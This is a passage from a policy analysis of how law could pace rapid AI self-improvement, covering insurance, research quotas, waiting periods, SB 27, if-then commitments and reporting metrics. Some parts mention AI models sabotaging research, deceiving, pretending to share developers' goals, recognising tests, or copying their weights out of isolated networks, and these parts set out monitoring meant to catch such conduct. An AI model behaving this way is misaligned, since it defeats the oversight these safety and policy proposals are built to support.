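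Trout replies that a company's wealth already limits its liability in practice. A legal cap set well above that wealth, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would therefore make developers pay for more of the risk than they do now. He suggests that raising the cap far beyond $200 billion would make companies do less AI work without making them more careful. A $200 billion cap would answer much of Weil's objection, but the nuclear limits would not, because a leading AI developer may be worth many times $13.5 billion.

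Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee for the risk it takes on. The fees would go back to the industry to fund research on reducing that risk. In the $1 trillion example, a fee matching the government's share would be about $1.97 billion, which closes the gap that Weil complains of. Trout concedes that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe either. The fee can still discourage dangerous work, even if no one could ever collect on the policy. To set it, officials must estimate the probability of catastrophe, and developers would lobby hard for a low figure. If the government provides the guarantee without a proper fee, the public takes the losses while companies keep the profits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises this concern about state-backed compensation in general.

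### If underwriters refuse to quote

If no insurer will offer cover, a rule that forbids deployment without insurance is a ban. In the earlier worked example, the rule's cost would rise from the hedge's 5 units towards the ban's 400 if rapid self-improvement does not happen. Allen similarly says of AI insurance in general that many companies treat an activity they cannot insure as almost illegal.

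Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring only as much cover as the market sells. If they required $300 million, OpenAI's reported cover, the insurance would be cheap, but developers would pay for only 0.03% of the expected harm in the clinical-trial case. Lawmakers could also let developers insure themselves, as large companies often do through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Trout would prohibit pure captives for catastrophic risks because no independent insurer would judge the risk. Weil's alternative, extra capital from investors, has a milder form of the same problem because investors share in the profits if the gamble succeeds.

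Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, and no single company would control the board. But the members might still share an optimism about AI, and they would all be racing to develop it. If developers failed to form a mutual, Trout would have the government require insurers to offer cover through a joint company, probably at higher premiums.

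Requiring an insurer to cover every developer is probably the only way to make the rule acceptable to people who doubt the risk, because the worst a developer would then face is a high premium. But the insurer could not turn away a reckless developer. It could only charge more, and a company that expects to earn $100 billion may pay it.

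## Hard limits on the pace of development

A hard limit stops dangerous research at a set point, however much the company would pay to continue, while damages and insurance premiums only put a price on it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, makes the main theoretical case for a hard limit. It considers a developer that learns about a technology's dangers before the regulator does and has little reason to report them honestly.

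### A developer that knows more than its regulator

In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. The developer chooses a level of research, l, which for AI could be the computing power used to train the largest models. The developer and the regulator start with the same estimate of the probability that the technology is beneficial. The developer learns more as l rises, and decides at each level whether to continue. The regulator does not see what the developer learns, or know how quickly it is learning or whether it is learning anything.

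Whatever the probability, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, perhaps because it ignores some of the harm to other people, keeps more than its share of the benefits, or is less averse to risk.

The regulator announces in advance a charge, φ(l), that the developer will pay if it stops at level l. It wants the schedule of charges with the best average result, counting benefits, harms and revenue, under the least favourable way in which the developer could learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this schedule achieves it:

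φ(l) = λ if l ≤ L

φ(l) = ∞ if l > L

The developer pays a fixed fee λ to begin, pays nothing for further steps, and must stop at the quota L. Let U(l) and V(l) be the payoffs that the developer and the regulator, respectively, expect from research up to level l under their initial estimate. The quota is the level that maximises U(l) − U(0) + V(l), and the fee is U(L) − U(0).

Suppose the developer and the public each gain 1 per unit of research if the technology is beneficial and each lose 1 per unit if it is harmful. If it is harmful, the public also loses 0.1 × l², where l is the total amount of research, and the developer ignores this extra loss. Both initially believe there is a 60% chance that the technology is beneficial, so the developer expects to gain 0.2 per unit and would never choose to stop. The formulas give a quota of 5 and a fee of 1.

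The fee equals what the developer expects to gain by going to the quota without learning anything, so the developer is just willing to pay it. Learning can only make the permission more valuable, because the developer can always ignore what it learns. The regulator can therefore count on the revenue.

If bad news makes the developer pessimistic enough to stop early, the more cautious regulator would want it to stop too, so no charge is needed. A charge on each further step could make the developer stop when the regulator would have preferred it to continue.

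The quota deals with what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the developer is confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same information would stop. In the example, a developer whose estimate had fallen to 51% would still want to continue indefinitely, while a regulator with that estimate would want to stop at 0.2 units. The quota ends the research at 5 units however confident the developer is.

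The limit also ends some research that both the developer and the regulator would want. If good results raised the developer's estimate to 80%, a regulator that knew about them would want research to continue well past 5. But the developer asks to continue whether or not the results are good, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that no schedule of charges can reliably separate the two cases when the regulator must prepare for the worst.

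The proof starts with the case where the developer learns nothing. No schedule can guarantee the regulator more than the best result in that case, which is 1 in the example. With the fee and quota in place, learning cannot make the result worse, because the developer either stops early, which the regulator welcomes, or reaches the quota, where good and bad news average out.

### Why a tax on research can fail

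Suppose the regulator instead charges 0.5 for each unit of research. The developer now continues only if it thinks the technology is at least 75% likely to be beneficial. An early result either raises its estimate to 80% or shows that the technology is harmful. At 80%, its expected gain is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5, or 0.1 per unit. This is the same at every level, so it never stops. The regulator's expected result, including the tax, is:

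0.8l − 0.2(l + 0.1l²) + 0.5l = 1.1l − 0.02l²

| Level of research | Regulator's expected result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 5 |
| 100 | −90 |
| 1,000 | −18,900 |

The regulator's loss is limited only by the limit of the technology. Raising the rate does not solve the problem. If the rate is below 1, a sufficiently confident developer will continue without end, and if it is above 1, the developer will do no research even when certain that the technology is safe.

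This developer goes too far because it doesn't mind risk, but a cautious developer can also go too far if it becomes more confident each time nothing goes wrong. In the worst case for the regulator, the developer learns nothing at first. After that, each step has a chance of revealing a danger, and each step that reveals none makes the developer just confident enough to take the next. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider this pattern natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme. An AI company that has trained several generations of models without a catastrophe is in a similar position.

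In one of their examples, each side's loss from a harmful technology grows as e^(γl), where l is the level and γ measures aversion to risk. Let γ be 1 for the developer and 3 for the regulator. A developer that expected to learn nothing more would continue to level 5 only if it put the chance of harm below about 1 in 22,000. At that threshold, the developer's expected loss is 0.007, but the regulator's is 148, up from 2.4 at the threshold for level 1. Whenever the regulator's γ is more than twice the developer's, the regulator's loss grows faster with each level than the developer's threshold falls, so the regulator's expected loss has no upper bound.

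A tax that rises steeply enough with each unit would also work, because continuing eventually becomes too expensive for anyone. A quota is the extreme case of such a tax.

### Moving the quota

A permanent quota would hold back a safe technology forever, so Koh and Sanguanmoo let the quota rise or fall as the regulator learns. They prove that this adaptive quota gives the best guarantee. It must respond only to the regulator's own beliefs, because a developer that wants to continue has an incentive to report good news and withhold bad news. A quota based on the developer's assurances would again allow development to proceed on weak optimism.

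In the running example, a regulator that ran its own tests at the start and expected to learn nothing afterwards would set these quotas:

| Regulator's probability that the technology is beneficial | Quota |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 5 |
| 80% | 30 |
| 95% | 180 |

A regulator that did not care about revenue would set each of them at half that level.

The table also shows that the quota depends heavily on the starting probability. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing what the developer will learn, but it does require an estimate of the danger, and someone who starts at 95% wants a quota 36 times as high as someone who starts at 60%. The model therefore gives people who disagree about rapid self-improvement a reason to prefer a cap to a tax, but a hedge also needs an agreed number, and the model doesn't help them reach one.

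### Assumptions that matter for AI

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that research is irreversible, since people who have learned to build a bomb do not forget how. This assumption fits AI well, because a company that has discovered a better training method cannot unlearn it. If research were reversible, a regulator could let it proceed and undo it after learning that it was dangerous.

They also assume that the regulator can enforce the quota. If the penalty for exceeding it is a fine that a company can afford, the company can pay the fine and carry on. The model includes only one developer, so it leaves out the possibility that a quota lets a rival outside the regulator's reach take the lead.

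Payments in the main model cannot depend on whether the technology turns out to be harmful. An extension allows limited payments after the harm is known, which reduce but do not eliminate the conflict between developer and regulator. Near-miss damages could therefore work alongside a quota, and would make the developer want to stop sooner.

### When waiting teaches nothing

The developer in this model learns only by going further, so a quota stops both the research and the learning. Whether slowing down helps depends heavily on where the evidence comes from. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a case in which evidence about harm reaches everyone over time, whatever companies and regulators do. Joshua Gans built on their work with a model in which society learns only if people adopt the technology.

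A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case full use brings 10 a year, and a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case a year of full use costs 100 and people then abandon it. These are the expected totals over ten years:

| Use in the first year | Evidence arrives with time | Evidence arrives only through use |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 60 | 60 |
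| None | 72 | 52 |
| 5% | 71.4 | 71.4 |

If evidence arrives with time, waiting a year gains 12. If it arrives only through use, waiting loses 8, because society faces the same gamble a year later. A small trial does well in both cases if it reveals as much as full use and does only a twentieth of the harm. A trial of AI that improves its successors may not meet either condition, because some dangers could appear only at scale and a single system could do all the damage.

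In AI research, a delay is most useful if it lets people study an existing model before the company relies on it. They learn much less about a model from postponing its training.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

A real quota needs a measure of l. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a newly trained model predicts text it has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's description of it as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, or pretraining loss. If q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

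Loss = average of −ln(q)

Perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the broader case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would require safeguards before each step up in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

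This resembles an adaptive quota, except that in Pachocki's version developers commit themselves. If they also decide when they have reached the milestone, a weakly optimistic company will tend to conclude that it has. Koh and Sanguanmoo's argument would apply only if an outside body made that judgment.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the company's own loss figures, but raised three objections. The first is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving feedback. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores Kaplan used for several OpenAI models. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss.

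| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Close to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Close to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Close to GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also argues that companies could evade the limit with almost no downside, by changing training in ways that worsen the loss but leave the model just as capable. The AI Futures Project shares this concern. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, even though such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text.

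Kaplan's last objection is that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica notes that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. They might then make a large jump as soon as the limit rose.

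Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). An independent tester could make the levels comparable by measuring every model's loss per character on the same secret text, but this would not stop companies from deliberately raising their models' loss.

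The limit would rarely make companies wait if progress stays gradual and monitoring keeps up. It is weakest in the dangerous case, a very fast intelligence explosion, which would probably depend on improving existing models without a full training run each time. Pretraining loss does not measure those gains. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be good as one part of a larger set of rules, and harder to manipulate than safety arguments written by the companies themselves. Kaplan would add measures of a model's final capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last comes closest to measuring recursive self-improvement directly.

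### Anthropic's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants a legal limit on its pace. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version as an experiment.

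This wait is close to what a hedge should be. It applies only to research on making AI more capable, so a company can still sell the new model, test it or use it for safety work. It also slows development proportionally more as progress speeds up. In the earlier calculation of an intelligence explosion, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and a 14-day wait would lengthen it by at most about a tenth. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks, so the same wait could make it take twice as long.

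The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both use the AI Futures Project's modelling to estimate how much different waiting periods would delay various milestones.

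| Milestone | Source | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | Lifland | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland | About 4 weeks | About 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock's result implies that, if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a company would have to wait almost six months after each new model to gain one year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short and compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop.

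Even these estimates may overstate the rule's effect. Lifland assumes that the 60–90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, but Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to count. Measuring progress from the last model that completed a waiting period would prevent this.

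### The six-week training delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision. He calls the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

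Lifland reports a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is so small because Anthropic's staff and AI systems can continue other research and use any better methods they find when training starts.

Both men can be right, because a six-week delay may erase much of Anthropic's lead while barely changing when anyone reaches a dangerous capability. For society as a whole, the delay does little harm but also brings little benefit. If the hedge in the earlier worked example still cost 5 units but prevented only 5 units of harm, its break-even probability would rise from 1.2% to 50%. This comparison leaves out the delay's main purpose, which is to better protect the model's weights. That protection could be valuable even if the delay postpones the model by only days.

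Investors did not seem to regard either measure as a serious burden. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*. A one-day price change is weak evidence, and this one followed news of a 14-day wait, not the 60 to 90 days proposed for the law.

The larger problem with voluntary delays is that a company can shorten them just when they start to hurt its business. After earlier pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A common rule would also hurt each company less, because the company would not lose ground to competitors bound by the same rule.

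### A cap on research computing

In December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill with two binding limits, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe in *Analyzing SB 27*. From April 2027, the largest developers would have to wait before using a new model to automate AI research, and could devote only a set percentage of their computing power to developing frontier AI. The bill covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 calculations. Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

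The waiting period restarts whenever the developer changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even a minor round of extra training counts, so developers cannot use small improvements to avoid the wait.

The computing cap would restrict the self-improvement loop more directly. It would cover training runs, experiments and the AI agents that do the research, so a company could not escape it by switching from pretraining to reinforcement learning. If rapid self-improvement never came, the cap would do more harm than a waiting period, because it would hold back ordinary research all year round. Companies could offset some of that loss by using the spare chips to serve customers.

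How much a cap on research computing would slow progress depends on the percentage of chips it allows. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI matches human experts at today's running costs. A tenth of those chips could still run hundreds of thousands, so a 10% cap would slow research mainly by limiting experiments. If AI systems learned to get more from each experiment, progress could speed up again within the cap.

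## Reporting duties and rules that take effect on warning signs

A permanent cap on research computing slows ordinary research even if rapid self-improvement never begins. Lawmakers could avoid most of that slowdown by agreeing now on a strict rule that takes effect only when a measurable warning sign, called a trigger, appears. Until then, companies would pay for little more than the measuring.

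A rule of this kind has five parts. Suppose the sign is the pace of software progress, which has recently doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months:

1. Measure: every quarter, each leading developer reports how much computing power it needs to train a model to a fixed standard.
2. Set a threshold: the rule applies if efficiency doubles in 2.25 months or less, which is twice the recent pace.
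3. Confirm: an outside tester checks the company's figures.
4. Respond: the company stops using its newest model for AI research.
5. End: the company may resume once its monitoring catches an agreed share of planted sabotage attempts, or after six months unless a regulator renews the order.

Lawmakers need to settle all five in advance. If the rule doesn't specify the response, a warning sign will only start a debate about what to do, and a new law could take two years to pass. A rule that doesn't say how the response ends also gives people who doubt the risk good reason to see it as a ban with a delayed start.

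### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) sets out the design in detail. A developer or regulator commits that if a model has capability X, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, then protections Y must be in place, and that development will wait for them if necessary. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea a year earlier.

His main example is a model that can coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if it gives this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then release the model only if attempts to get such help from it reliably fail, and must store it securely enough that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that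 can't do both should not even keep the model.

Testers can't run the real experiment, so they give the model strictly easier tasks. A model that fails them is probably well short of the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not have crossed it. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, which means responding when the tests suggest the tripwire is near. With a larger buffer, testers miss fewer real dangers but raise more false alarms.

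Like Hanson's liability rule, the commitment appeals to people who disagree about when the capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon can sign because they think the commitment will soon bring important protections, while those who think it is decades away can sign because they expect the commitment to require little beyond testing.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing for large profits, and wanted regulation to follow once companies had learned which tests and protections worked. He also warned that the design suits a few distinct catastrophes better than dangers that build up through many small incidents. Later that year, he proposed six candidate tripwires in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024).

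### What developers did with the idea

By April 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all had safety policies that covered the risk of AI improving AI, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). A later safety report found that the number of companies with such policies had doubled in a year but that evidence of their effectiveness "remains limited" (TechInformed, *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*).

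Anthropic has been the most open about what went wrong. It built its first policy, in 2023, on if-then commitments. Anthropic (2026) credits that policy with making the company develop better filters against requests for help with weapons. The company activated these filters in May 2025. But the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, yet passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

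Anthropic adopted the safeguards anyway, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it separated what it would do regardless of what competitors did from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It reasoned that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful companies set the pace of development.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated research, which the company can meet in either of two ways:

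- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- The company observes or expects AI progress at twice the previous pace, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

The previous pace is the fastest that the company sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Doubling it means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective. This is much harder than doubling each researcher's output, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

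Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep complete logs of AI development and have AI search them, systematically assess its models' behaviour, and publish risk reports with outside review. It also planned to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, and completed that goal in October (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the response as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap. None of these measures is a pause, so the response is much milder than Karnofsky's.

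On November 2, 2026, Anthropic warned in an amended filing for its share sale that it might imminently meet the threshold. It added that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it happened, as reported in Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026). Three days later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

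On November 9 Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. The next day the company announced that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Counting expected progress makes sense when the danger is speed, because a company that waits to observe a doubling will respond late. But it also means the company's own forecast determines when the rule applies. Anthropic can also rewrite the rule. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, though the July version was still in force on its policy page in early December.

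People may also get used to warning signs as they appear. The blog post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause development if AI seemed deceptive or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things or come close, and the post argues that companies should pause as if they had made the commitment. But a sign that seemed alarming in 2020 may seem less alarming after years of study. The post makes a better case for binding commitments than for an immediate pause, because a threshold has no effect if everyone can reinterpret it after a model crosses it.

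### What companies would report

Companies use new AI systems internally first, so most of the evidence about an intelligence explosion will be in their records. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require companies to give standard reports to officials and outside auditors.

Reporting duties could help show how likely an intelligence explosion is. Companies would report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research. Economists need these figures to estimate r, the returns to research effort. Credible estimates of r currently range from well below 1 to well above it. Even if no rule's trigger depended on these figures, they could narrow the disagreement that makes hedges necessary.

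Companies would also report signs that an intelligence explosion had begun, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of improvement in algorithms. Finally, they would describe how they decide to expand internal use of AI, where it takes part in important research decisions, who supervises it, and what incidents have occurred.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They consider four promising for confidential reports to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

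| Metric | What it measures | Promising for government reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tests | How well AI does tasks such as replicating papers and choosing ideas to test | |
| Team comparisons | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams perform on the same research tasks | |
| Oversight red-teaming | How often a company's monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research | |
| Misalignment tests | How far models tend to deceive, sabotage or cheat, and how capable they are of it | |
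| Computing efficiency | The yearly fall in computing power needed for a given score | |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own reports of AI use and productivity gains | |
| High-stakes decisions | How far AI takes part in choices about research priorities, training and release | Yes |
| Researchers' time | How people divide their hours among research activities | |
| Oversight reviews | The share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of human oversight | |
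| Subversion incidents | The number and severity of real attempts by AI to undermine research | Yes |
| Research staff | The number, seniority and performance of human researchers | |
| Use of computing power | How companies divide it among research activities | Yes |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of AI research spending | Yes |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take at each level of human approval | |

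Only the research tests and team comparisons indicate in advance that AI could take over research. Most of the other metrics show how much of the research AI has already taken over, or how well people are supervising it. Every metric has weaknesses. The research tests mostly cover software engineering. Misalignment tests may understate the problem because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Red-teaming measures whether a company would catch sabotage, but not whether its AI would attempt it.

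Measures are more informative in combination. For example, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increase, that is a stronger warning than either change alone. Companies may publish only flattering results, which is a good reason for the law to specify which measures they must report.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic and OpenAI publish several metrics that could serve as warning signs, but that neither has proposed values at which these would trigger limits. In a survey they cite, 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, yet researchers doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One worried that the more concrete a red line was, the less it would have to do with the intelligence explosion people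 fear.

### Preparing the response

Chan and colleagues think preparations must be ready in advance, so that governments can activate them as evidence emerges. They ask policymakers to consider these measures:

- Accredited auditors or government bodies would evaluate AI systems before companies used them internally, or work inside the companies.
- Officials, data-centre operators and AI companies would develop ways to pause particular AI research workloads.
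- Companies would have to meet certain conditions to continue, such as adequate monitoring or a limit on how far capabilities may rise in a given period.
- Some tests and research systems would run on isolated networks, so that an AI could not escape or copy its own weights elsewhere.
- Governments would keep emergency plans for a loss of control, mass unemployment or an international crisis, and rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games.

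Evaluating models before internal use is particularly important for a hedge, because a model checked only before public release could already have helped build its successor. A false alarm would be much less disruptive if a company could pause particular workloads. It could suspend automated experiments while still serving customers and perhaps continuing safety research, provided that operators can tell these workloads apart.

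Such preparations add to the ongoing cost. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends a fully verifiable data centre, government research programmes on verification, and ways for intelligence agencies to monitor computing power. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse a badly designed mechanism to slow every company except one it favours. A published threshold, with independent confirmation that it has been crossed, would make such abuse harder.

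Officials also need to decide which AI systems to watch. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced a project to work on this with the Future of Life Institute, backed by an $875,000 grant (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). According to IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, there is still no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. IST plans to set out a path from monitoring to stronger responses for systems that can modify their own behaviour.

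The institute expects self-improvement to come through gradual gains in models, their tools and the software that coordinates them. If so, testing each model separately could miss the change, and evaluators would need to test the whole set-up, including the AI's permissions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how much a company's internal set-up can differ from its public product. Companies often use internal versions trained to comply with any request, and may let them edit experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

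Bodkin and colleagues offer the most complete example of a response with a defined end. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who may not use AI to answer. Together, those people must thoroughly understand the research's design, how its code behaves and how the work was done. They don't have to explain the inner workings of a model, which nobody in the industry understands well.

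If contributors fail to show that they understand a piece, its development stops, along with any release that depends on it, until they can. After repeated failures, their unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. The contributors can appeal.

This trigger causes little disruption at first, because a single failure stops only one project. It also concerns human understanding of the work, which companies are already losing. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. However, people can understand a change and still be wrong about whether it is safe. And if AI produced research much faster than anyone could study it, the audits would limit progress to the speed of human reading. That might be desirable in an intelligence explosion, but the disruption would no longer be small.

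### What the law requires for internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, explicitly cover internal use, while the EU's AI Act does so less clearly. Kwon and Casper compared the three laws as they stood in January 2026, along with the code of practice that helps developers comply with the EU law.

| Duty | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
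| Assess the risk | Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including AI that evades oversight | Same | Developers that sign the code must assess risks throughout a model's life |
| Report regularly | Confidential summary of internal-use risk assessments every quarter | Same | General safety framework, with a detailed model report only when the model goes on the market |
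| Report incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours on the same condition | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life |

New York also requires large developers to register every two years, so officials know whom to supervise. California has no register, but unlike New York, it protects certain safety staff who report concerns.

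Kwon and Casper identify three gaps. The first is scope. Both state laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to hours of use, the share of research, or how much staff rely on the results. The EU law covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use but, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), never plainly states that this includes internal AI models. It also exempts some scientific research.

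The second gap is timing, because companies largely decide which changes are important enough to report. A company might assess a system in January, then train it further and give it new tools every day in February. By March the system could be far more capable, but if each change was minor by the company's own criteria, none would require a new disclosure. The next quarterly summary may or may not reveal the difference.

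The third gap is that regulators lack information. The state laws require summaries rather than the underlying test results, and regulators have no independent way to check those summaries. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. The bill's ban on deployment without compliance would apply only when a system leaves the developer's custody.

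In September, Chan and colleagues found that reporting laws still either did not cover internal AI research adequately or did not specify what to measure. These laws provide the first part of a trigger but leave most of the thresholds to companies. Under the EU code, for instance, developers define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. Lawmakers could improve these laws with little effort by defining "extensively" as a share of research computing and requiring the four metrics suited to confidential reports.

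### False alarms and missed warnings

Whether a trigger is a good hedge depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose the trigger costs 1 unit to maintain and a needless response costs 100. If rapid self-improvement never comes, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm. If it does come, there is a 50% chance that the trigger detects it and takes effect in time, which reduces the loss by 400.

Expected cost without rapid self-improvement: 1 + 10% × 100 = 11

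Expected benefit with it: 50% × 400 − 1 = 199

Break-even probability: 11/(11 + 199) = 5.2%

If the same response were always in force, it would bring a loss of 100 without rapid self-improvement and a gain of 400 with it, so it would be worthwhile only if the probability of rapid self-improvement were above 20% (100/500). A rule that waits for a warning sign is worthwhile at lower probabilities, and therefore to many more people, even though it misses half of the real cases.

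Now suppose progress is so fast that the rule works in time in only 5% of cases. The expected benefit falls to 5% × 400 − 1, or 19, and the break-even probability rises to 11/30, or about 37%. The table shows the expected gain from each rule compared with no rule.

| Probability of rapid self-improvement | Trigger, 50% detection | Trigger, 5% detection | Always in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −6.8 | −10.4 | −90 |
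| 10% | 10 | −8 | −50 |
| 20% | 31 | −5 | 0 |
| 30% | 52 | −2 | 50 |
| 50% | 94 | 4 | 150 |

If the chance of detection is 50%, the trigger is the best choice for anyone whose estimate is between about 5% and 31%. If it is 5%, the trigger is never the best choice. Anyone whose estimate is below 20% should then prefer no rule, and anyone with a higher estimate should prefer the permanent rule. With these costs, the trigger is not the best choice for anyone when the chance of detection is below about 11%.

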